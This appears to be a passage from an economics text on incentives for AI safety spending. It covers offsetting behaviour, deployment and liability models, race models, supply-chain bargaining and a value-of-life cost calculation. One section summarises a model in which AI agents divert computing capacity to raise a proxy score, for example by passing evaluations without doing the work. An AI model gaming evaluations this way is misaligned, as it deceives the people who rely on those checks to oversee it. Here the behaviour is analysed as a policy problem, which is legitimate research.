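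Choi's model turns out to be a special case of Shavell's. If q is defence per unit of deployment, the firm's profit is

(θ + μ)·N − N²/2 − N·[q + κθ/(1 + q)]

The term in square brackets is Shavell's sum of the cost of care and the expected harm per unit of activity. The firm chooses q to minimize that sum, whatever N is, and then chooses N by weighing the benefit of another unit against the sum.

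The idea that people respond to safer equipment by taking more risk is older. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, found signs that American drivers took more risks after the government began to regulate car safety. In Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he says he found that the 1966 rules, which required seat belts and other devices, caused more accidents but made them less harmful, so the number of drivers killed did not change. Economists call this response offsetting behaviour, or the Peltzman effect.

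Theory alone does not determine how large the offset is. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) show in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* that a driver who buys an airbag might sensibly keep the added safety, drive faster, or even drive so much faster that the risk of injury rises.

### How large are the offsets?

The same study provides some of the stronger evidence for a large offset. Earlier researchers had mostly compared totals for cities, states or whole countries, where a device can look more effective than it is because careful drivers buy it first. Winston and colleagues followed 1,307 individual drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, including 271 who switched to a car with an airbag. They found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, although engineers had estimated that airbags would cut the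 chance of injury by 20 per cent. But only 32 of the 646 accidents in the sample involved even a possible injury, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

Racing drivers may offset safety changes even more, since they are paid to drive fast. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examines Formula One from 1963 to 1973 and estimates that safety changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

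Most evidence from ordinary roads points to small offsets. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but the direct benefit of the devices was much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that seat belts save lives, though fewer than the American road-safety agency had estimated, and found no significant support for offsetting.

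Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated that analysis with 22 more years of data. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among people in vehicles by 5 to 9 per cent. If belted drivers had become more reckless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen. Most estimates show no such rise, although several that give more weight to populous states show one where a state tightened an existing law. Peltzman now calls his own study "a primitive piece of work", and Peltzman and Strong say the remaining dispute is about the size of the offset in particular cases.

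These results bear less directly on Choi's model than they seem to. Anderson and colleagues measure deaths per mile travelled, so they would detect drivers taking less care on each mile but not drivers travelling more miles. In the healthcare example, reduced care alone cancels only part of the benefit of better controls, and the increase in activity pushes losses above their starting point.

Studies of face masks have examined the two responses, care and activity, separately. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (2023) found that people took less care, standing closer to someone wearing a mask, but that the compensation was "at best partial". Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used smartphone location data to study activity. Americans under orders to wear masks spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home and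 went to restaurants more often. It was unclear whether infections rose or fell overall.

Some have argued that riskier or wider use will offset safety improvements in AI, but no one has yet measured the effect. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that developers who make a component more reliable may encourage riskier use of the whole system. It cites seat belts as the precedent, but the evidence on seat belts only weakly supports this. A better reason to expect large offsets with AI is that a firm can multiply its use of a system within months, while few people would double their driving because they had an airbag.

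### Harm to outsiders

A breach can also hurt customers, suppliers and the public. Choi supposes that outsiders lose e for every 1 that the firm loses. A planner who controlled both deployment and defence would solve the firm's problem with (1 + e)κ in place of κ, which gives the first-best level of deployment:

θ + μ + 1 − 2√((1 + e)κθ)

A regulator who can limit deployment but must leave defence to the firm should choose the second-best level:

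θ + μ + 1 − (2 + e)√(κθ)

The second-best level of deployment is never higher than the first-best and is usually lower. The firm ignores outsiders when it chooses its defence, so each unit of deployment does more harm than it would if the planner chose the defence.

For financial services, Choi assumes that e is 1. The firm deploys 1.84, compared with a first-best level of 0.53 and a second-best level of 0.26. For healthcare, where e is 1.5, the first-best and second-best levels are both zero.

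Accident law offers two more policies to compare with a limit on deployment. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays for outsiders' losses only if its care falls below a standard that the court sets. Under strict liability, it pays for them however careful it was. Shavell shows that both rules lead to the right level of care, but only strict liability also leads to the right level of activity. Under negligence, a firm that meets the standard of care can ignore outsiders' losses when it decides how much to do.

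The next table applies his analysis to the financial firm. The net benefit is the firm's profit minus outsiders' losses, before any compensation.

| Policy | Defence per unit | Deployment | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 1.84 | −1.22 |
| Negligence rule | 1.24 | 1.65 | −0.49 |
| Limit on deployment | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Strict liability | 1.24 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

The negligence rule more than doubles the firm's care, but society would still be better off if the firm used no AI. Most of the harm here comes from too much activity, so even a crude limit on deployment does better than the negligence rule. The choice of policy matters much less where outsiders lose little. In retail, with Choi's figure of 0.3 for e, the net benefit is between 2.49 and 2.61 under all four policies.

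Shavell suggests that courts set standards for care but not for activity partly because they would struggle to work out the right amount of activity or to observe the actual amount. AI systems can log their own use, which makes activity easier to observe, but courts would still have to work out the right amount. Under strict liability, victims who can choose their exposure to the risk have too little reason to limit it if they know the firm will compensate them. Shavell shows that no liability rule based on care alone can correct the activity of both sides.

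Harm to outsiders also widens the range of capability, θ, over which more capable AI should be deployed less. For the financial firm, first-best deployment (the best level for society) falls until θ reaches 2.5, but the firm's own choice starts to rise at 1.25. If θ goes from 2.0 to 2.2, the firm raises its deployment from 1.84 to 1.88, even though the first-best level falls from 0.53 to 0.51.

Choi regards limits on deployment as a fallback and prefers policies that lower κ, such as requiring firms to separate their data and restrict permissions. Because of the offset, however, lowering κ can leave outsiders worse off. If the healthcare firm lowers κ from 2.00 to 0.71, its profit rises by 2.9, but outsiders' expected losses rise from 3.0 to 4.7. The net benefit improves from −2.5 to about −1.3, which is still worse than using no AI. To protect outsiders, better controls would therefore have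 to come with liability or a limit on deployment.

### What the results depend on

Choi varies several parts of the model besides γ. In one variation, the value of each unit grows with θ^η instead of θ. This amounts to varying γ, because the result depends on how fast authority grows relative to productive value. With η set to one half, as with γ set to 2, deployment among firms that buy defence falls at every level of capability if κ is above one quarter.

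In another variation, the reorganisation that raises μ also exposes more of the firm to a breach. If a fraction ω of μ adds to the damage, deployment falls with capability only when θ + ωμ is below κ. For the healthcare firm at θ = 1, the paradox still holds if ω is below one half.

The contest function matters more because it depends only on the ratio of defence to deployment, so the breach probability settles at 1/√(κθ) however widely the firm deploys. Two hospitals with the same controls and the same AI system would have equal breach probabilities even if one used AI ten times as widely. This follows from the formula and is not a finding about security.

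Choi also considers p = N^β/(N^β + s) with β above 1, so that wider deployment makes the firm harder to defend, and finds that this can strengthen the paradox. Values below 1 are at least as relevant to AI, because they describe defences that many uses share. When β = 0, p = 1/(1 + s), as with safety training that the firm pays for once. The next table gives the model's solution for that case, with θ = μ = 2.

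| Industry | Deployment | Total defence | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 3.35 | 1.18 | 2.18 |
| Financial services | 3.10 | 1.78 | 2.78 |
| Healthcare | 2.81 | 2.35 | 3.35 |

Both surprising results reverse. Healthcare now spends the most on defence and has the highest expected loss. Its deployment still falls as capability rises, but only until θ reaches about 0.3, instead of 2. Choi's conclusions therefore apply to defences whose cost grows with use, such as monitoring each AI agent, but not to a laboratory that relies mainly on training its model to be safe.

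The size of the offset also depends on how easily the firm can expand. If the cost of reorganisation is N⁴/4 instead of N²/2, wider deployment becomes expensive much sooner. With Choi's contest function restored, the expected loss is 1.6 in retail and 2.0 in healthcare, so the safer industry now loses less. This change doesn't affect the deployment paradox, because capability still changes the value and the security cost of each unit in the same way.

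The industry figures are illustrations, because Choi describes the calibration as ordinal, meaning that it preserves the ranking of industries by the severity of their losses but does not estimate how much AI they use. Even the list of industries with a paradox depends on the scale, because the paradox requires κ above 1 and Choi chose to set κ to 1 for the average industry. If Choi had set κ to 1 for healthcare instead, no industry in the table would have a paradox.

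Using breach costs to set κ has a further problem. IBM's figures measure the whole cost of a breach, which in the model is κNθ and so already reflects how widely a firm deploys AI. At the levels of deployment that the model recommends, a breach costs 3.7 in retail, 4.6 in financial services and 4.0 in healthcare. IBM's figure for healthcare is 2.8 times the one for retail and well above the one for financial services. IBM's data cover breaches of every kind, so the model should not be expected to match them exactly, but it does not reproduce even the ranking of sectors that was used to set κ.

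The model omits two effects that could change the results in opposite directions. Its attackers do not respond to what the firm does, whereas real attackers might put more effort into attacking a more capable system. AI might also help firms detect breaches and enforce permissions, in which case κ would fall as θ rises and the paradox would weaken.

Choi proposes a test that would need data on each firm's breach costs, its controls and the authority it gives AI. If firms with high losses and weak controls keep widening their use of AI as it improves, without pausing, the deployment paradox does not describe them. A second test follows from the contest function. Among firms with similar systems and controls, breach rates per unit of exposure should not vary with deployment if Choi's version is right, and should fall with deployment if defences are mostly shared.

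## Adding competitors, customers and suppliers

The firm in Choi's model has no rivals. When other firms' choices affect a firm's profit, its best choice depends on theirs, and the modeller has to compare Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no firm would gain by changing only its own choice.

### Direct effects and responses

Suppose each of two developers wants a safety budget of 40 plus half of its rival's budget, because a rival that spends more on safety puts it under less pressure to hurry. Both settle at 80. A new liability rule then makes each want to spend 10 more than before, whatever its rival spends. If its rival stayed at 80, each would move to 90. But each also responds to the other's increase, so they settle at 100. The total effect of 20 is the direct effect of 10 divided by one minus the response to each extra unit of the rival's spending, or 10/(1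 − 0.5). The same formula applies to Baumol's declining city.

If the developers free-ride on each other instead, each might want 120 minus half of its rival's budget. They again start at 80, but now their responses to each other reduce the rule's effect.

| | Both budgets before the rule | Both budgets if the rule covers both | Budgets if the rule covers only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows its rival | 80 | 100 | 93, and 87 for the rival |
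| Each free-rides | 80 | 87 | 93, and 73 for the rival |

A regulator who watched only the developer under the rule could not tell the two cases apart.

Some evidence suggests that people in a race respond to each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices on what their opponent had done before, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The game was simplified, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the response than for its size.

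These models may also have several equilibria. Suppose two developers each earn 10 if both take care and 4 if both cut corners. If only one takes care, it earns 2 and the other earns 8. Each does best by matching the other, so both taking care and both cutting corners are equilibria. With a fine of 1 for cutting corners, both equilibria remain. With a fine of 3, the only equilibrium is for both to take care, and they would continue to do so even if the regulator later abolished the fine. The effect of a change can therefore depend on which equilibrium the developers started in.

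*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies a race in which two firms choose how fast to develop AI and risk disaster once capability passes a safety threshold. In one equilibrium, equally advanced firms pause when they are slightly above the threshold and race when they are far above it. In a second equilibrium, they always race. If the risk grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, even safety progress almost as fast as the maximum speed of development does not remove the second equilibrium.

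### When cheaper compute makes disaster more likely

Computing power, or compute, is an input to both capability and safety, so a government or cloud provider might try to improve safety by changing its price. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute at a price r per unit and divide it between safety, x, and performance, y:

- Performance: P = B·y^β
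- Safety: S = A·x^α/P^τ

S measures the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster. If S is 9, the developer avoids disaster with probability 9/10. The exponents α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and A and B are constants. The original notation is p, s and θ for P, S and τ. That θ is not capability, and β here is not the exponent in Tsoy's cost formula.

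The safety-tax parameter is τ. If τ is zero, better performance does not make a system harder to keep safe. If τ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the developer devotes more compute to safety. If τ is negative, better performance makes a system easier to keep safe.

Each developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. The winner receives a prize of 1 if no disaster occurs. If a disaster does occur, every developer loses an amount d. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins.

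With two identical developers, the first-order conditions give the amount of money each spends on the two uses of compute:

r·x = α·σ·(½ + d)/(1 + S)

r·y = β·σ·[¼ − τ·(½ + d)/(1 + S)]

Here σ = [S/(1 + S)]² is the chance that neither developer causes a disaster. The right-hand sides contain S but not the price, so if the price halved and S did not change, each developer would spend the same money and get twice as much compute for both uses. Doubling both x and y multiplies S by 2^(α − τβ), so S can stay the same only if τ equals α/β. Cheaper compute makes disaster less likely if τ is below α/β and more likely if τ is above it. Spending then adjusts to the new S, but this cannot reverse the effect if α is at most one half and τ is not negative.

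Jensen and colleagues reach the same condition by computing equilibria for many sets of parameter values, and describe it as a robust observation, not a theorem. (Their introduction states the condition the other way round, but their equations support the version given here.)

In the next table, the price of compute falls to an eighth of its initial level. The parameters α, β and d are all one half, and A is chosen so that each developer starts with a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

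| τ | Chance of disaster at the old price | Chance of disaster at the new price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 10% |
| 1 | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 19% | 21% |

In the last row, each developer buys almost nine times as much compute for safety and about three and a half times as much for performance, yet disaster becomes more likely. So a developer's claim that its safety work is growing faster than its capability work is weak evidence that its systems are getting safer.

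Which row is realistic depends on values that nobody has established. Jensen and colleagues do not estimate τ, but they cite evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness improve at similar rates as language models grow, which suggests that α and β are close and the dividing line is near τ = 1.

### Subsidising one developer

Changing the price of compute for one developer has less predictable effects. A large enough subsidy, though, brings the chance of disaster as close to zero as the government likes, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can use its cheap compute for safety. This holds only if a disaster would harm the developer and the prize does not grow with performance. A developer that valued more powerful AI for its own sake would keep spending on performance after its rivals had dropped out.

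A smaller subsidy can make disaster more likely, because it may only narrow the gap between the developers or push the one behind to cut corners. If τ is high enough, it is better to subsidise the developer that is better at producing performance, since a wider lead relieves the pressure on it. But in some cases with a high τ, giving no subsidy is safest.

Helping the more cautious developer can also backfire. If caution means that it would lose more in a disaster, a subsidy may do more good if it goes to the reckless rival, which reduces its safety effort more sharply when it falls behind than the cautious developer does. If caution instead means believing that safety is hard to achieve, subsidising the cautious developer is better when only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival believes that safety takes almost no effort.

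These reversals make an unconditional subsidy a poor safety policy. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary by one of the three researchers, suggests a discount for developers that pass a safety audit. This would reward safety directly, whereas an unconditional price cut also subsidizes performance.

### More firms in the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of industry resources is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring catastrophe, or "doom".

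A simpler example, which is not their model, has the same pattern. Equal firms share the pool, and each devotes a fraction z of its resources to speed. A firm's chance of winning is its share of total speed, and if it wins, the chance of doom is z. Winning safely is worth 1, and doom is worth −1 to every firm. With n firms, z = (n − 1)/(3n − 1) in equilibrium.

| Firms | Chance of doom | Expected payoff to each firm | Payoff to a firm that quits alone |
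|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 | −0.27 |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 | −0.31 |

With four or more firms, all would be better off if nobody raced, since each would then get zero instead of an expected loss. But a firm that quits alone gives up its chance of the prize and still suffers if a rival causes doom. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar critical market size, above which firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. As Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three work, firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This would explain why some executives warn about AI and keep building it, and why a firm might ask for regulation that binds its rivals too.

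A binding commitment by one firm to go slower can reduce the risk and leave both firms better off. In the two-firm example, suppose one firm binds itself to devote only 10 per cent of its resources to speed. The other firm's best response is to reduce its own fraction from 20 to about 15 per cent, and the chance of doom falls to 13 per cent. The firm that committed is more likely to lose the race, but its expected payoff still rises from 0.20 to 0.22, and its rival's rises to 0.38. A non-binding promise would not be enough, because once the rival had slowed down, the first firm would gain by going back up to about 18 per cent.

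In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of doom depends on the number of firms. Below the critical market size, it lowers that chance because firms use part of the increase for safety, while above that size it raises it. A limit on compute could therefore do harm in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A cautious public project could also help by leading private firms to slow down, even though it adds a competitor.

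The result about adding firms applies when they share a fixed pool of resources. Entrants that bring new money increase both the number of firms and the total resources. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy too early, but that firms may also wait too long to learn from a rival's experience.

### Customers and suppliers

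Competition can have a different effect when a firm suffers from the accidents it causes. In Tsoy's supply-chain model, one provider sells access to a language model to several firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the fee, adds training of its own, and competes for customers. The firms, not the provider, lose reputation or face penalties when accidents happen.

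Safety training lowers a firm's cost per customer, so the firm can take customers from its rivals. This adds to the firm's customers but not to the industry's total, so firms invest more in safety training than would maximise the industry's combined profit.

The table applies Tsoy's formulas to moderately substitutable products (γ = 0.5) and errors that fall with the square root of training data. It shows the training behind each firm's product, scaled so that the market level with two firms is 100, and assumes that the provider's contribution is small.

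| Firms | Market level | Best for industry profit | Best for market welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 83 | 120 |
| 10 | 58 | 23 | 56 |

With ten firms, each invests two and a half times as much as the industry would like, yet its product has 42 per cent less safety training than with two. Each firm has fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of training. "Competition raises safety investment" is therefore true relative to the level that maximises industry profit and false relative to a market with fewer firms. (Market welfare here adds customers' gains from the product to profits, but does not directly count the harm they suffer in accidents.)

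The provider's training serves every firm, so its value grows with the number of firms, and in a large enough market the provider may do all the training. It may still do too little, because it recovers only part of the benefit through fees. For example, the provider collects only a quarter of the training data that would be best for the industry if firms pay by subscription and do some training themselves, the provider gets half of the surplus, and its training carries over to firms' tasks with an exponent of one half. The firms would gain by jointly paying for more, but each bargains separately. Fees per token make the problem worse, because they also discourage use.

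### Standards, fines and subsidies

Suppose each product ends up with 100 units of safety training, 40 from the provider and 60 from the firm. If a regulator makes the provider supply 70, the firm adds only 30 and the total stays at 100. The rule may still save money, because the provider trains once for all firms, but it makes products safer only if it requires more than 100 units.

A minimum standard for the finished product works more directly. A standard of 80 changes nothing, while a standard of 130 raises the total to 130 if the firms keep using the model. If the standard is too strict, they may stop using the model.

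Fines and subsidies change how much training firms want to do. Under the same square-root law, doubling the cost of avoidable accidents raises training by 59 per cent, and so does halving the firms' cost of training. Fines reduce profits, though, and subsidies require public money. A subsidy to the provider has no effect on total training if it only replaces training that firms would have done, but it raises the total once the provider does all the training.

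None of these measures lowers safety in Tsoy's model. According to Tsoy, weak regulation can lower safety in a model by Laufer and colleagues (2025), which has one provider and one firm. Tsoy attributes the difference to that model's simpler quadratic costs and its lack of explicit bargaining and downstream competition.

An example separate from both models shows why bargaining can matter. Suppose the only possible levels of safety training are 0, 6 and 10 units, which make a product worth 20, 44 and 54 respectively. Training costs the provider 1 per unit and the firm 3. If each receives half of the product's value, the firm chooses to do no training and the provider does 10 units. Now suppose a regulator requires at least 6 units.

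| Provider's training | Firm must add | Provider's payoff if it gets half the value | Provider's payoff if the firm's training costs come off first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 22 | 13 |
| 6 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 17 | 17 |

In the third column, the provider stops training and leaves the firm to meet the standard, so total training falls from 10 to 6. In the last column, the two sides split what remains after the firm has paid for its training. The provider then bears half of any cost it passes on, and continues to do 10 units itself. Tsoy's bargaining works similarly, since a firm with higher safety costs will agree only to a lower fee.

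A stricter standard also prevents the fall. If the regulator required 10, the firm could not afford to do all the training, and the provider would have to contribute. Before predicting that a weak standard will backfire, an analyst should therefore check whether contracts let a provider pass safety costs to its customers without accepting a lower price.

### Market discipline for AI agents

Prices may also affect AI systems that pursue goals of their own. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents. An agent cares about the firm's profit, but also about a "proxy score", which it can raise by diverting capacity from useful work. For example, it might pass an evaluation without doing the work the evaluation was meant to measure.

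Diversion makes useful AI scarce, which gives agents that put some weight on profit more reason to stop diverting. Suppose output is the square root of labour times useful AI capacity, and the number of workers is fixed. If agents divert three-quarters of their capacity, output halves. Wages also halve, because firms want fewer workers at the old wage, and the profit from one more unit of useful capacity doubles.

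Shared risk weakens this discipline. Pinter assumes that total diversion raises the chance of a loss that reduces every firm's income but does not change the proxy score. If diversion in the example also creates a 60 per cent chance that all output is lost, the expected profit from one more useful unit is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 times its original value, so useful work is less attractive than before anyone diverted anything. There can then be two equilibria, one with little diversion and one with a lot. There would be only one if the chance of loss did not depend on diversion.

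When all firms spend more on verification (checks that make diversion less attractive), useful capacity rises and wages rise with it. Useful work then becomes less profitable, which offsets part of the reduction in diversion. Extra verification therefore does not always leave people better off, but a small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to verification can.

Private investors ignore the shared risk that their capacity adds, so they may build too much in an economy with one sector. Pinter also gives a two-sector example in which they build too little in one of the sectors. Expanding AI in the device sector makes software relatively scarce, and the higher software price draws the software agents back to useful work.

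Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values. Their central answers imply a single equilibrium with fairly low diversion. This gives little reassurance about real markets, because the answers are opinions from the kind of system under study, not measurements of how agents trade off profit against proxy scores.

### When outside safety work crowds out a developer's own

Charities and universities also pay for safety work, and developers may respond by doing less. In the earlier example with stakes of 10,000, the developer spent 100. If a charity supplies 30 units of the same work, the developer spends 70 and its system is no safer. A developer that bears only 1 per cent of the losses would have spent 10 without the charity. It now spends nothing, so total safety work rises by 20, from 10 to 30. This crowding out cannot exceed what the developer would have spent on the same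 work.

Developers and governments often judge risk by the incidents they see, so outside safety work that prevents incidents may also weaken the pressure to prevent more. Suppose the number of visible incidents in a year is 120 minus all units of safety work, and the developer does 3 units for each incident. In equilibrium, there are 30 incidents and the developer does 90 units of work. If outsiders then contribute 40 units, the new equilibrium has 20 incidents and the developer does 60 units. Incidents fall by 10, but they would have fallen to zero if the developer had kept doing 90 units.

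The offset is three-quarters because the response is 3. With a response of 0.5, it would be one-third. The offset is complete only if developers respond without limit or, as in the charity example, aim at a fixed total. The argument therefore depends on measuring the response, because a plausible story about incentives doesn't establish its size.

The fall in the developer's budget may matter more than the number of incidents. If some dangers, perhaps including a catastrophe that can happen only once, produce no visible warning and only the developer's own work reduces them, the cut from 90 to 60 makes those dangers worse. Outside work is less likely to cause this problem if developers would not have paid for it and it does not suppress warnings, as with research on how to verify an international treaty.

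It does not follow that outsiders should let incidents happen. Incidents are certain to harm people, and they help only if somebody draws the right lesson in time. A developer may respond by fixing only the fault that everyone saw.

### Which changes have a clear direction

The effects in this table are those in each model's equilibrium, after everyone has responded.

| Change | Model | Effect on safety |
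|---|---|---|
| Cheaper compute for all developers | Jensen and colleagues | Safer if τ is below α/β, less safe if above |
| Very large compute subsidy to one developer | Jensen and colleagues | Safer, if disaster is costly to it and the prize is fixed |
| Modest compute subsidy to one developer | Jensen and colleagues | Either direction |
| More firms sharing a fixed pool of resources | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Less safe |
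| More resources for every firm | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Safer below the critical number of firms, less safe above it |
| More firms using one provider's model | Tsoy | Less safe while firms do some of the training, safer once the provider does it all |
| Higher fines for accidents | Tsoy | Safer, if firms keep using the model |
| Minimum safety standard | Tsoy | Safer or unchanged, if firms keep using the model |
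| Weak safety regulation | Laufer and colleagues | Can be less safe |
| More verification, same AI capacity | Pinter | Higher wages offset part of the fall in diversion |
| More outside safety work | Warning-sign example | Fewer visible incidents, but hidden dangers may grow |

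## Putting numbers into the model

A model can show that the best safety budget rises with the stakes without showing how large the budget should be today. To get an amount, the modeller has to calibrate the model by choosing values for its parameters. Choi's calibration was only ordinal and preserved a ranking of industries, but setting a budget requires actual quantities. The four that matter most are the size of the loss, its probability without extra safety work, the effectiveness of spending, and the period over which costs and losses count.

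For everyday failures, a developer can measure most of the model's inputs. It has records of how often a chatbot gives a wrong refund and what each one costs, and it can compare error rates before and after extra training. There are no such records for a catastrophe that has never happened, but governments have put a price on the risk of death, so estimates of the loss still have some basis in evidence. The probability is a matter of judgement, and the effectiveness of spending mostly is too.

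The period depends partly on a forecast of when the danger will arrive and partly on a choice about how much weight to give later losses. It is also easy to compare costs and losses over different periods by mistake. A programme that costs 1 a year for ten years and prevents a single expected loss of 5 looks worthwhile if the modeller compares 5 with 1, but its total cost is 10.

### Pricing a risk of death

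Economists price small risks of death with the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. American agencies use a figure of about $10 million. The newsletter Platypus Economics applies it to airbags, which cost about $6 billion a year in the United States and save about 5,000 lives. That is about $1.2 million per life saved, well below $10 million, so airbags are worth their cost.

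Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the risk that AI kills everyone. Jones, a Stanford economist, has taken leave to work at the AI developer Anthropic. According to Platypus Economics, he wrote the paper before that move. The figures below come from the March 2025 version.

Jones takes it as given that society will develop advanced AI, and asks how much income people should give up to make it safer. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of T years. Until then, a typical person gives up a share s of each year's income. With income set to 1, the person maximises

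u(1 − s) + [1 − p(s)]·V

Here u is the satisfaction from consumption, p(s) is the chance of extinction, and V is the present value of the life that follows if there is no catastrophe. (Jones writes x and δ for spending and risk, and uses θ for how quickly extra consumption loses its value, not for capability.) The trade-off is the same as in the basic cost formula, except that each further sacrifice hurts more than the last. In Jones's version, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them.

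Ten million dollars is about 180 times average annual consumption in the United States, which was $56,000 in 2023. Jones applies this value to a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live. After ten years, 30 of those years remain, so Jones reduces the value by a quarter. Discounting at about 1 per cent a year then brings it to roughly 122 times annual consumption.

The effectiveness function is an exponential curve with a floor:

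p(s) = p₀·[(1 − φ) + φ·(1 − ξ)^(Ts)]

The initial risk is p₀, and φ is the share of it that spending can remove. The exponent, Ts, is total spending measured in years of national income. Each year's worth removes a fraction ξ of whatever removable risk is left. Jones's baseline has an initial risk of 1 per cent, of which half is removable, and each year's worth of income halves the removable part. Over ten years this gives

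p(s) = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(10s)

Jones finds that the best share of income to spend on safety is 15.8 per cent in each of the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. When he varies one input at a time, the best share ranges from 5.9 per cent, if only a fifth of the risk is removable, to 29.5 per cent, if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one.

He then runs 10 million simulations that draw the inputs at random from ranges he considers reasonable. The initial risk, for example, ranges from zero to 2 per cent. The recommended share averages 8.1 per cent and is at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs. But in a third of the runs, the recommendation is to spend nothing. If the initial risk can be as high as 10 per cent, the average rises to 20.7 per cent, and the recommendation is to spend nothing in about an eighth of the runs.

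A simple test explains the runs in which optimal spending is zero. Let W be the most that people would pay, in years of income, to remove all the removable risk. Jones shows that they should spend nothing if ξ·T·W is below about 1. In the baseline this product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It falls below 1 if the removable share is a fifth as large, if each dollar is a fifth as effective, or if the initial risk is 0.1 per cent.

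### A problem with the units

The 15.8 per cent figure is inconsistent with the paper's own value of life. A person who gives up 15.8 per cent of $56,000 for ten years pays about $88,000. In return, their chance of dying falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life.

The cause seems to be that Jones's equation uses ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk, but compares the benefit with only one year of cost. The paper's opening argument avoids this problem by spreading the benefit over time. Removing a 1 per cent risk is worth $100,000 per person, which Jones divides over 10 to 20 years to get 5 to 10 per cent of income a year. However, that is the value of removing the whole risk, and the 15.8 per cent programme removes only a third of it.

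Counting all ten years of cost changes the answer as much as dividing the initial risk by ten would. The first three figures in the middle column of the table are Jones's, and the rest follow from his formulas.

| Initial risk | Best annual share, Jones's equation | Best annual share, counting ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
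| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

With the full cost counted, spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4 per cent. At 1 per cent, the first dollar buys about 42 cents' worth of safety. The best level of spending would also be zero in most of the simulated runs, since they use the same equation. Caring about one future generation makes some spending worthwhile even at a 1 per cent risk, but only about 5 per cent of income rather than 29.5 per cent.

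Large budgets may still be justified. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Anyone who accepts those estimates and Jones's guesses about effectiveness still gets a recommendation of 8 to 16 per cent. But the paper is wrong to present its conclusion as robust to a risk of about 1 per cent.

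### An extension and some objections

Jones also gives a quick estimate that needs no effectiveness curve. If 1 per cent more spending lowers the risk by 0.01 per cent, the risk is 1 per cent and a life is worth 180 years of consumption, the best share is about 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8 per cent. An extension of the model adds concern for strangers. In this version, people divide their income between consumption, AI safety and saving lives abroad, and existing foreign-aid budgets show how much they care about the last. Since AI safety protects strangers too, the recommended share rises from 1.8 to about 4 per cent.

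The extension is appealing because it infers people's altruism from what governments already do. But the 1.8 per cent estimate has the same problem with units. For a ten-year programme, a life is worth 18 periods of consumption rather than 180, which lowers the estimate to about 0.18 per cent.

The $10 million is what people would pay to protect a life, so it isn't directly comparable to the cost of saving one. The online post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* objects that charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates charities, save a life for about $5,000, or 2,000 times less. A fair comparison would be between that $5,000 and the cost of saving a life through AI safety.

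In Jones's baseline, paying $88,000 each to cut the risk by a third of a percentage point costs about $27 million per life saved, counting only the lives of the people who pay. An American programme would also protect the rest of the world, which has more than 20 times as many people as the United States, so counting everyone lowers the cost to a little over $1 million per life. That is cheaper than airbags, but still far more than $5,000. A government deciding how much of its citizens' income to spend on safety and a donor with a fixed charitable budget can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same figures.

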